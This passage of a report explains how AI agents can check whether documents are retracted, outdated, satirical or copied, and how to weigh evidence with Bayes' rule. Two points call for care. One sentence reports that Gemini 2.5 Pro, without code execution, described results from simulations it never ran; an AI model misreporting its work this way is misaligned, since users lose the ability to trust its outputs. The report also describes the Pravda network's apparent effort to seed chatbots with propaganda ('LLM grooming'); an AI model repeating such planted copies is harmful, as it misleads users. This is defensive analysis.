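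The same problem affects the overviews in the nine-tool test. Copilot included only two retracted papers without a warning, but it may never have found some of the other 13. Labenbacher and colleagues later tested matched papers that had not been retracted and reported that the tools found them in up to 90 per cent of cases, but this later test used newer versions of the tools.

Yao and colleagues want developers to train models to recognise the retraction mark on a paper's first page. Labenbacher and colleagues instead want tools to check references against live records after the model has written its answer, since nobody can remove a retracted finding from a model that has already learned it. The live check seems more dependable, because a journal can retract a paper after a model's training ends, and an agent may have found a copy without the mark. Labenbacher and colleagues add that research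 tools could reasonably exclude retracted papers by default, but that a general chatbot may do better to show them with a clear warning. A historian of the vaccine scare, for example, needs Wakefield's paper.

### Where an agent can look up a retraction

Retraction Watch's database contained more than 60,000 retractions by June 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). The database is now part of Crossref, a non-profit that registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers. An agent can send a DOI to Crossref's public interface and get back a structured record of the paper. If the publisher or Retraction Watch has reported a retraction, the record lists it as an update and gives the DOI of the retraction notice. Crossref also offers the Retraction Watch data as a file, which suits a system that checks thousands of papers at once.

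PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, labels a retracted paper "Retracted Publication" and the notice "Retraction Notice". An agent can check these labels on a single record or use them to filter a search. The notice and the paper are separate records. *Retraction* (Aldosari, 2024), for example, withdraws a case report about a hernia that contained an inflamed appendix. The notice has its own DOI, and its one-line abstract gives the case report's DOI. Because the notice repeats the paper's title, a careless agent could count them as two articles on the same hernia.

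Searching titles for a warning is less dependable than using the labels. To collect stem-cell papers from PubMed, Yao and colleagues had to search titles separately for "retraction", which found 96 articles, and "retracted", which found 37.

An agent should open the retraction notice, because the reason for a retraction affects what a reader can still use. Made-up data are worthless as evidence, but results retracted because the same paper was published twice may still be good. The nine-tool test included a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 because of faults in how the researchers had assigned some participants to diets. The journal published a reanalysis at the same time, with similar results. An agent that reported only the retraction would be correct but would give the user the wrong impression of the evidence.

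Crossref and PubMed also record corrections and expressions of concern, which are editors' warnings about unresolved problems in a paper. Both databases have gaps, because many government reports, company documents and web pages have no DOI, and some publishers are slow to register notices. An agent that finds no retraction in either database therefore can't conclude that the document hasn't been retracted.

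### Old versions and near-identical records

A document can also go out of date without being retracted. Legislatures amend laws, companies restate their accounts and medical bodies revise their guidelines, and the old text often stays online with no link to the new one. An older document can also be accurate but cover the wrong period, as when someone who wants a company's 2022 figures finds its 2021 financial statement.

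In November, Sugue (2026) reported in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* that Seekr, an AI company, had tested this with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. It gave them to two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Given only the correct statement, Llama answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen 92.5 per cent. When Seekr added similar statements from other years alongside the correct one, accuracy fell to 85 per cent for Llama and 87.5 per cent for Qwen. When the system had to search all the statements itself, accuracy on the questions it answered was 37.1 per cent with Llama and 30.4 per cent with Qwen.

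Most of the fall in the full search came from retrieving the wrong record, probably because two annual statements may differ in little more than the year and the figures. A search that compares overall meaning then rates them almost equally close to the question. A system could avoid many of these errors by recording each document's year and version and filtering by them before comparing meanings.

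The smaller fall is harder to fix by improving the search, because the models had the right statement and still answered from another one. On 80 questions, the fall was eight more wrong answers for Llama and four more for Qwen, so its exact size is uncertain. Seekr sells AI systems to organisations with large document collections and has an interest in showing that ordinary accuracy tests are not enough. But the statements are public, so the answers are easy to check, and both models had the same problem.

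An agent can also find the right information and then fail to use it. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) kept the information about a company fixed and surrounded it with 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated text. As the unrelated text grew, a disclosure about the company's risks stopped measurably affecting the models' investment judgements, even though the models could still retrieve it accurately. This also happened with more capable models, but only after more unrelated text was added. Systems that split and summarised the text lost the disclosure, but restating it in a structured form next to the decision restored its effect.

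An agent could plausibly lose track of retraction notices and version dates in the same way, though Liu did not test this. It may find a notice early in a long search, report it correctly if asked, and then write a conclusion that ignores it. An easy precaution is to repeat the document's status beside its claim just before the agent writes the answer.

Before choosing a version of a document, the agent has to establish which date the question concerns, because the newest version is not always the right one. If someone asks whether a company broke the law in 2019, the agent needs the law as it stood in 2019. A legislature may also pass an amendment that takes effect two years later, so the latest text may not be in force yet.

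### Bixonimania, an invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She explained the plan in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She made up a university because AI developers rank universities highly as sources, and a researcher because a person at a credible institution carries more weight than a company. Her team published two blog posts in early 2024, then two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

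*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April under the names of four invented authors, Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a computer model that supposedly detected the disease from pictures of eyelids with 92 per cent accuracy. The next sentence calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". The conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature", and the acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise.

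The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reports a randomised trial of blue light. Its methods section describes recruiting "Fifty made-up individuals". Both papers credit their funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery".

The abstracts contain no such admissions. An agent that read only the abstract of the machine-learning paper would read that bixonimania affects about one person in 90,000. It would need some physics to notice that the "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The abstract of the trial mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has only types I to VI. It also describes fifty participants split between two groups, but a table later in the paper lists fifty in each. An expert could use these clues, but anyone who read either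 paper as far as the methods or results could have learned the truth without them.

Chris Stokel-Walker reported on the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the chatbot answers from that report and dates them to April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about eyelid colour and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

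Some of the April 2024 answers may have relied on the blog posts alone, because the trial paper did not yet exist and the machine-learning paper was online for only the last few days of that month. Answers that came so soon are more likely to have come from a live web search than from training on huge collections of web pages, which Osmanovic Thunström emphasised, because training a new model takes months. The reported answers are individual examples, so they show that chatbots repeated the invention but not how often.

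In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of dark circles under the eyes in 250 patients at a hospital in India. In its discussion section, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source. Osmanovic Thunström said that this mention made chatbots treat the disease as more real, though she gave no before-and-after figures.

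*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, a week before *Nature*'s report. An agent that looked up the article's DOI during the 16 months before the retraction would have found no retraction notice. The preprint server withdrew the trial paper on 10 April and now marks it *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), with a statement that the content was "fabricated and non-authentic". The trial paper's web page displayed the line "You are already at the latest version" before the withdrawal and still does, so that line doesn't show whether the paper has been withdrawn.

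### Which check would have caught it

The preprints were not authentic as research papers. Their authors and university did not exist, and nobody had carried out the studies. A search for the university would have exposed them, because it would have found no campus, staff or other research. Smithsonian magazine translates the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "lying loser". An agent that judged the papers by their host would have missed this, because the preprint server really had posted both on the dates shown on them.

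Both papers stated plainly that their subjects were made up, so readers could have found this out without checking anyone's identity. Smithsonian magazine concluded that the scientists who cited the papers had failed to read them. It is less clear whether the chatbots failed in the same way. They may have received only an abstract or a blog post, or they may have had the whole text and failed to use it, like the models in Liu's experiment. The papers' clinical style may also have made the chatbots more likely to accept them, given how readily models accepted false advice in hospital notes.

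The *Cureus* article, by contrast, was authentic. Real doctors wrote it about real patients, and the sentence on bixonimania was a small part of a long discussion. An agent could have verified the authors and read every word without finding anything wrong. To find the problem, it would have had to open the cited preprint, as with the sources of the quotations in the two court orders.

Bixonimania was an easy test, since its inventor wanted careful readers to notice the joke. Someone trying to deceive would leave out clues like Starfleet Academy, and then reading the paper would not be enough to expose the fake. Bixonimania is also no longer a useful test of current chatbots, because several of them corrected their answers after *Nature*'s report, and a search for the name now leads to articles about the hoax. A chatbot that calls the disease fake today may have found one of those articles,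 so its answer doesn't show that it would recognise another hoax.

### Satire that loses its label

In May 2024, some of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, presented jokes as advice soon after their introduction to users across the United States. One suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an old Reddit joke. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained that a geological software company had republished the *Onion* article on its website. She announced that Google had limited satire and humour in the summaries, restricted user posts as a source of advice, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions.

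Limiting satire by website works while the joke is still on a humour site, but is less useful once somebody has copied it to a serious one, as happened with the rocks. In August 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) wrote about a case report in the journal *Medicine* on a man who supposedly had his heart in his abdomen and no symptoms. Sleuths believed that its images were taken from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition of the same name. A week later, the journal retracted the report and five others that shared authors with it. Until then, an agent would have found the report in a medical journal with nothing to mark it as a joke.

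An agent can look for the earliest appearance of an odd claim or image and see what kind of publication it came from. It can also check whether anyone has written about the claim without relying on that source. A real disease usually appears in textbooks, clinics' websites and patients' accounts over several years, while the invented disease bixonimania had a few blog posts and two preprints from a single spring. A newly discovered disease might have equally few sources, so a lack of sources is a reason to look further but doesn't prove a hoax.

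### An order for checking status

The checks below start with the quickest. An agent should complete them all for any document that an important part of its answer depends on.

1. Write down the document's DOI or, if it has none, its title, issuer, date and version. Write down the date that the user's question concerns as well.
2. Open the issuer's current page for the document and look for a notice of retraction, correction, withdrawal or replacement. An old copy may not have one.
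3. Read the whole text, including the methods, footnotes, funding and acknowledgements. Look for any statement that the content is fictional, satirical, a draft, a sample or a test.
4. Look up the DOI in Crossref, and in PubMed if the subject is biomedical. If there is a notice, open it and find out the reason and whether the authors have published a replacement.
5. Search the issuer's index for other versions, and choose the one that applied on the date in question. For a series such as annual accounts, check the year on the page from which the figure comes.
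6. If the document takes a claim from another source, open that source and repeat these checks on it. Give priority to claims that are surprising or that appear nowhere else.
7. Record the result and the date of the check beside the claim: current, corrected, under an expression of concern, retracted, replaced, not meant as fact, or no notice found. Keep "no notice found" separate from "current", which requires the issuer's own confirmation.
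8. Before reusing a stored result, repeat the lookups, since a journal or an issuer may have changed the document's status in the meantime.

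## Weighing one document and combining several

After confirming that a document is current, an agent has to work out how much it should change the probability of a claim. Bayes' rule gives the answer to anyone who can estimate the probabilities involved. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 20 per cent chance of being true has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

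odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a document would contain the claim whether or not it was true, its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

### One document

Suppose an agent finds a letter in which a factory's engineer apparently reports that a safety valve failed. Before reading it, the agent puts the chance that the valve failed at 20 per cent. The letter's weight depends on four other probabilities:

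- **a** is the probability that the letter is authentic, judged before reading its claim about the valve.
- **h** is the chance that the real engineer would report a failure if the valve had failed.
- **f** is the chance that the real engineer would report a failure if the valve had not failed.
- **g** is the chance that a forger would report a failure, whether or not there was one.

If the valve failed, there are two ways the letter could come to report it. The letter may be authentic and the engineer may have reported the failure, which has probability ah. Or a forger may have written the letter and included the claim, which has probability (1 − a)g. If the valve didn't fail, the same two routes have probabilities af and (1 − a)g. Dividing the first total by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

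LR = (ah + (1 − a)g) / (af + (1 − a)g)

The table applies this to a careless engineer and a careful one. When there was no failure, the careless engineer would still report one 30 per cent of the time, and the careful engineer 3 per cent of the time. Both h and g are 0.9 throughout.

| Chance that the letter is authentic | Careless engineer (f = 0.3) | Careful engineer (f = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | ratio 1, valve failed 20% | ratio 1, valve failed 20% |
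| 50% | ratio 1.5, valve failed 27% | ratio 1.9, valve failed 33% |
| 90% | ratio 2.5, valve failed 38% | ratio 7.7, valve failed 66% |
| 100% | ratio 3, valve failed 43% | ratio 30, valve failed 88% |

If the agent starts with an even chance that the letter is authentic and then proves that it is, the probability of a failure rises from 33 to 88 per cent when the engineer is careful, but only from 27 to 43 per cent when the engineer is careless. In the careless engineer's case, the valve probably didn't fail even though the letter is certainly authentic. Authentication can't give a document more weight than its source's reliability supports, because when a is 1 the formula reduces to h/f, which depends only on the engineer.

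The table also shows that authenticity checks are most useful for documents from good sources, so an agent should put the most effort into those. Even a one in ten chance of forgery cuts the careful engineer's figure from 88 to 66 per cent. When the chance is one in two, the careful engineer's letter is only slightly stronger evidence than the careless one's, because most false reports would come from the forger. With a careless source, the agent may do better to look for another witness.

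Sometimes authentication adds nothing. The Soviet government would have blamed German troops for the Katyn killings whether or not the Germans were guilty, so h and f were about equal. The top and bottom of the formula are then about the same for any value of a, and the ratio stays close to 1.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that a letter is equally likely to be authentic whether or not the claim is true. That assumption fails if people forge documents mainly when no real evidence exists. Suppose 80 per cent of such letters are authentic when the valve failed but only 40 per cent when it didn't. Proving the letter authentic then doubles the odds of a failure by itself. The careless engineer's ratio rises from 3 to 6, and the probability of a failure rises from 43 per cent to 60.

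It also assumes that forgers ignore the truth. The medieval owners who forged replacements for their lost charters did not, since they claimed rights they really held. If a forger would make a claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent when it is false, a document known to be forged has a likelihood ratio of 9. That is higher than the ratio for the careless engineer's authentic letter, so authenticating a document can lower its weight.

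An agent can also misuse the formula by changing a after reading the claim. An unlikely claim is a reason to suspect forgery, but the formula already takes this into account. With the careful engineer and an even chance of forgery, reading the claim lowers the probability that the letter is authentic from 50 to 18 per cent. If the agent then uses 18 per cent as a, it counts the claim's improbability twice and gets a result of 23 per cent instead of 33.

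Agents will rarely have measured values for these probabilities, but the arithmetic is still useful with ranges. If a conclusion holds for every reasonable value of f, the agent can state it with some confidence. Otherwise, the agent needs more evidence about the source.

### Schum's questions about evidence

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, worked out in detail what determines these probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Legal Concept of Evidence* lists his 1994 framework among ambitious attempts to analyse evidence across disciplines. Schum starts by distinguishing an event from testimony about it. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016) applies his method to history, using E for an event and E* for a witness's statement that it happened. A witness can report an event that didn't happen, so E* proves E only if the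 witness is perfectly credible.

Schum's *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* treats tangible evidence, such as an object or a photograph, separately from testimony. For tangible evidence, he asks whether the thing is authentic, whether the instrument or process that produced it represents the event correctly (accuracy), and whether the process would give the same result again (reliability). His sense of reliability is narrower than Duranti's.

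Schum judges testimony by the witness's competence and credibility. Competent witnesses were in a position to observe the event and understood what they observed. Credibility depends on veracity, objectivity and the quality of the observation, and a witness can fail on any one of them. Janabi, the informant behind the Curveball reports, lacked veracity because he did not believe what he said. A witness who sees what they expected to see lacks objectivity. A technician who misreads a dial in poor light may be honest and objective but has made a poor observation.

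Both sets of questions apply to most documents. The engineer's letter is a tangible object that someone may have forged, and it contains the engineer's testimony. Authenticity determines *a* in the formula, while accuracy, competence and credibility determine *h* and *f*. An agent that checks only the signature has answered only Schum's question about authenticity.

*Intelligence analysis connecting the dots*, a chapter Schum co-wrote, points out that most items of intelligence contain many details. An item's author may know some of these details better than others, as with the police report on a fight, so each statement needs its own likelihood ratio.

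### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long used a simpler system. British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer receiving a report rates its source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if there is no basis for judging. The officer separately rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth cannot be judged. A report rated A3 comes from a completely reliable source and is possibly true. In principle, an authentic report that is probably wrong gets A5 if it comes from a trusted source.

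The letter grade combines some questions that Schum separates. In the US Army's field manual FM 2-22.3, reproduced in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an A means that there is no doubt about the source's "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency" and that the source has a history of complete reliability. An officer may lower the grade because they doubt that a document is authentic or because they doubt that its author knew the facts, and later readers can't tell from the grade which problem to investigate.

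The number depends partly on how well the report fits what the service already knows, so an analyst who treats a high rating as new evidence and then adds the earlier reports that produced it counts those reports twice. The top rating also requires the confirming sources to be independent, which the officer may not have checked.

Officers are supposed to assign the two ratings separately, but studies since the 1960s suggest that they often do not. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe a 1968 study by Baker and colleagues in which the most common ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. In 1978, Miron and colleagues found that people may use the source's rating as a clue to the information's credibility, but not the reverse. Some matching is reasonable, since good sources are right more often. But an officer who always rates a trusted source's information as credible cannot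 record that the source is wrong this time.

Analysts also have trouble interpreting mixed ratings. In 1975, Samet asked US army captains to compare the likelihood of attacks on two camps, based on rated reports, and separately to assign a probability to each rating. About a third of their answers were inconsistent or ambiguous between the two tasks. Kelly and colleagues tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 people without analyst training. Participants rated the quality of information carrying various codes, and answered some questions twice. They were more consistent when the source and the information had similar ratings than when one was rated high and the other low. Their judgements of trustworthiness depended more on the source's rating than on the information's.

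### Several documents

With several documents, the agent multiplies their likelihood ratios if the documents are independent. Three such documents with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which raises the probability of a claim from 20 per cent to 87 per cent. If two of the documents are copies of the third, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability rises only to 43 per cent.

Independent witnesses usually agree about a real event because they all observed it. Witnesses are dependent if, when a claim is false, one witness's mistake would make the same mistake more likely in another. A copy always repeats the original's mistakes, but two engineers who read the same faulty gauge are also dependent, even if they have never met. The Soviet commission's witnesses at Katyn were dependent too, because the same officers had pressed them to change their stories.

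Many documents are only partly dependent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve. If k sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent sources:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones. As a rough guide, three such witnesses with a ratio of 3 each would raise the probability of the 20 per cent claim to about 57 per cent, between the figures for copies and for independent witnesses. The discount is slightly different for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculate that three agreeing reports from one source, each with a 65 per cent chance of being right, count as 1.7 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.6.

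### The rule for copied manuscripts

Scholars who edit ancient texts faced this problem long before the web. The author's own manuscript has usually disappeared, and dozens of later copies disagree about the wording. Textual critics work out which manuscripts descend from which, because choosing the most common reading would favour whichever mistake scribes had copied most often. They discard, as evidence of the original text, any manuscript that derives entirely from another that still survives, a step known as *eliminatio codicum descriptorum*. Such a copy adds no evidence because it either repeats its source or differs from it through the copyist's mistakes and guesses.

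Shared errors can show how documents are related. If a manuscript has all the errors of an older one and some of its own, it is probably a copy. Physical damage can be even better evidence. An Oxford manuscript of the *Discourses* of the philosopher Epictetus has a stain covering several words. The other surviving manuscripts lack those words, so scholars concluded that all of them descend from the stained one. An agent can use the same method by looking for a misspelt name, a wrong date or an odd translation that several web pages share.

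The rule has exceptions. A copy becomes valuable if the original is later lost or damaged, as when a newspaper reprints a press release that the company then deletes. A copy may also contain new evidence, as when a copyist consults a second manuscript or a reporter adds an interview to an agency story, but only the added material counts as new.

Editors are trying to recover a text, whereas an agent is usually trying to find out what happened. If two newspapers summarise a company's lost press release, comparing the summaries may help to reconstruct the release. But they still count as only one source for the event it describes, because both rely on the company's account.

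Copies are common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9 per cent to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28 per cent of the collection and so left out the near-copies of many articles. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 came from a news agency, 40 from papers with the same owner and 22 from syndicated material. In 27 others, the match was false and resulted from shared text such as login notices.

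### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is separate from the newspaper of that name, shows the scale that copying can reach. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine, so they can look like local news. But the network produces no original content, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes it as republishing Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources.

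An agent that treated these sites as separate witnesses could reach an absurd conclusion even if it distrusted each one. If it gave each site a ratio of only 1.1, which is very weak evidence, and all 150 sites repeated a claim, multiplying the ratios would raise the claim's odds by a factor of about 1.6 million. The agent should instead follow the textual critics and trace each article to its origin, discarding the copies. If the origin is a Russian state agency that would make the same claim about the war whether or not it was true, the remaining ratio is close to 1.

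Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network affects chatbots. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* describes a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, of ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. NewsGuard argued that the network was deliberately targeting AI systems, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

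Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this explanation. From Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to four chatbots. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. Their sample of 13 prompts is small, as is NewsGuard's sample of 15 stories.

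Two later audits had opposite results. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and found a very high rate of repetition. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro automatically generated thousands of questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news about Ukraine, and found a low rate.

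| Audit | Systems | Questions | Answers that repeated or matched the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false stories from the network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked stories | 5% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Contested subjects with little other coverage | 70% and 71% |
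| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 leading models | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% |

These figures can all be right, because the audits asked different questions. Greene and Shapiro give the best estimate for questions about the war in general. They argue that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it was too small in scale, and report that when models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they challenged it more than half the time. They also found that models sometimes cite Pravda sites, but cite reliable news sources far more often. GDI's figures show what can happen when nobody else has covered a subject, which an average over many questions can hide.

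In a data void, an agent that correctly counts copies as one source may still not find the answer, because there may be no other sources. If it traces every result to the same state agency, it should keep roughly the probability it started with and tell the user that it found no independent source.

### Whether models count copies as witnesses

None of these audits varied the number of copies, so they can't show whether repetition caused the false answers. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repeating a table reversed models' preference for government sources. Metales and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on false claims about invented people, giving models either one report or three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one report and 71 per cent after three. For Phi4, a somewhat larger model, the rate rose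 from 21 to 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 per cent after one report, so more copies could raise its rate by at most 7 percentage points.

Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story did not reliably help. The note had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64 per cent of the false claims after one report without a note. Three labelled copies should have had the same effect as one report, but the note seems to have acted as a warning.

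Removing the copies worked better. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed models only the earliest report from each chain of copies. The models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies, and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. The researchers' text-matching program found 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second test flagged articles that lacked new names, dates and figures. It caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites but only 17 per cent of the cases in which journalists had adapted the same source, because journalists usually add details. Neither test detects separate outlets that agree to tell the same lie.

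A model may recognise that two documents share an origin and still treat them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial often produces several. In one example, GPT-5.5 received a report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and had to choose which of two further papers came from an independent trial. It correctly chose the paper on the ARISE trial all ten times. In five separate conversations, it assessed the evidence after receiving a second STRIVE paper, and each time it marked that paper as independent corroboration. It made the same error with two other drug treatments.

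Asking the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from four in five answers to none in two later cases, while the model still gave credit to the independent trials. These are few cases, and the results for smaller models were mixed. The second STRIVE paper may contain useful new detail about the trial, so the agent should read both papers but count them as one trial.

Telling a model to count each source only once can make it less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated exactly how the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical reports from one source as nearly three independent ones. Telling the models to use only each source's earliest report helped Haiku when the later reports were pure copies. When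 the reports contained separate evidence, the same instruction made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed it and ignored information they should have used.

Opus and Sol were given the dependence as numbers, which web pages do not supply. When Shao and colleagues described it only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the exact answer depended on numbers the models no longer had.

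### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

Tests have found that models often combine evidence badly. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), researchers gave a model 25 facts supporting a hypothesis it had considered likely and 25 against it. The model's estimate of the hypothesis's probability fell to 0.51, whereas a Bayesian calculation that included the model's earlier opinion gave 0.74. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence made models less confident. But Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely.

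The strongest recent results depend on giving a model time to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, created fictional worlds in which models had to identify a protein from a series of experiments. The models received the starting probabilities and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods. Without reasoning, their final probability for the correct protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian program. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact probability, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as successfully as the program.

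In a harder version, no simple formula gave the likelihoods, so the calculation needed a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could use Python, it matched the exact program. An agent should therefore do this arithmetic in code and keep the inputs where someone can inspect them.

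Long tasks bring other difficulties. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates in games drifted away from Bayes' rule as play continued. Filbry and colleagues also found that probabilities a model gave in separate conversations often contradicted each other. For example, its probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to more than 100 per cent. These contradictions were much rarer within one conversation. An agent that divides a question among sub-agents and combines their probabilities may have the same problem.

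The sub-agents' findings may also corroborate one another only weakly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same underlying model or the same document collection may provide much less independent information than three messages suggest. If all three found the engineer's letter, their agreement adds nothing to the letter's likelihood ratio. Each sub-agent should therefore pass on the document behind its finding, so that the agent combining the results can count the independent sources.

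## Building source judgements into retrieval systems

An agent that answers thousands of questions can't investigate every document it finds, so designers often decide in advance which sources it should favour. They can choose which documents go into the collection, rank trusted sources higher in the search results, steer the model to rely more on some passages than on others, or instruct the agent to investigate its sources. Ranking and steering usually depend on a source score, a number for how much the system should trust a source's content. These methods can reduce the harm from obviously bad sources, but a designer also needs to know what each one does when a trusted source is authentic but wrong.

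### A closed collection or the open web

Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland, answers the public's questions about the European Union. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI version of the service before Iceland's referendum of 29 August on resuming EU accession talks. Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice. The first answers drew only on about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. For the second, Gemini searched the web, with instructions to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

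| Reviewers' judgement | Curated articles | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |
| At least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The curated articles often didn't cover the question, and the model usually reported this instead of guessing. Web search nearly always found something relevant, but in 65 of 187 answers a reviewer flagged at least one source, usually as untrustworthy. The 6 per cent flag rate for curated articles isn't comparable, because reviewers could flag those only as outdated. Most flags also came from a single reviewer. Web answers with flagged sources addressed the question about as often as other web answers and read about as well, so an editor who checks only the text of an answer will miss many weak sources.

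An agent that can use only the approved collection has little chance of discovering that an article in it is wrong. Nobody had updated these articles since 2013, so one of them could be an authentic, expert account of a rule that the EU had since changed. The reviewers flagged outdated articles in 16 of the 262 curated answers they examined. A web search might have found the current rule. Whoever runs a closed collection therefore has to keep checking that its documents are still current. Einarsson and colleagues also suggest a mixed design where the agent searches the web but can fall back on the service's own articles.

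### Multiplying relevance by a source score

A designer who keeps the whole web in play can still move trusted sources up the results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to do this in July. They gave each type of source a reliability prior, a score that applies before anyone reads the document. Peer-reviewed papers got 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, users' posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The researchers chose these values by judgement and don't claim that they are the best ones. The system then works in four steps:

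1. It measures how similar each document's meaning is to the question's.
2. It collects the 15 most similar documents, three times as many as it needs, so that the priors have room to change the order.
3. It multiplies each document's similarity by the prior for its source type.
4. It passes the five documents with the highest results to the language model.

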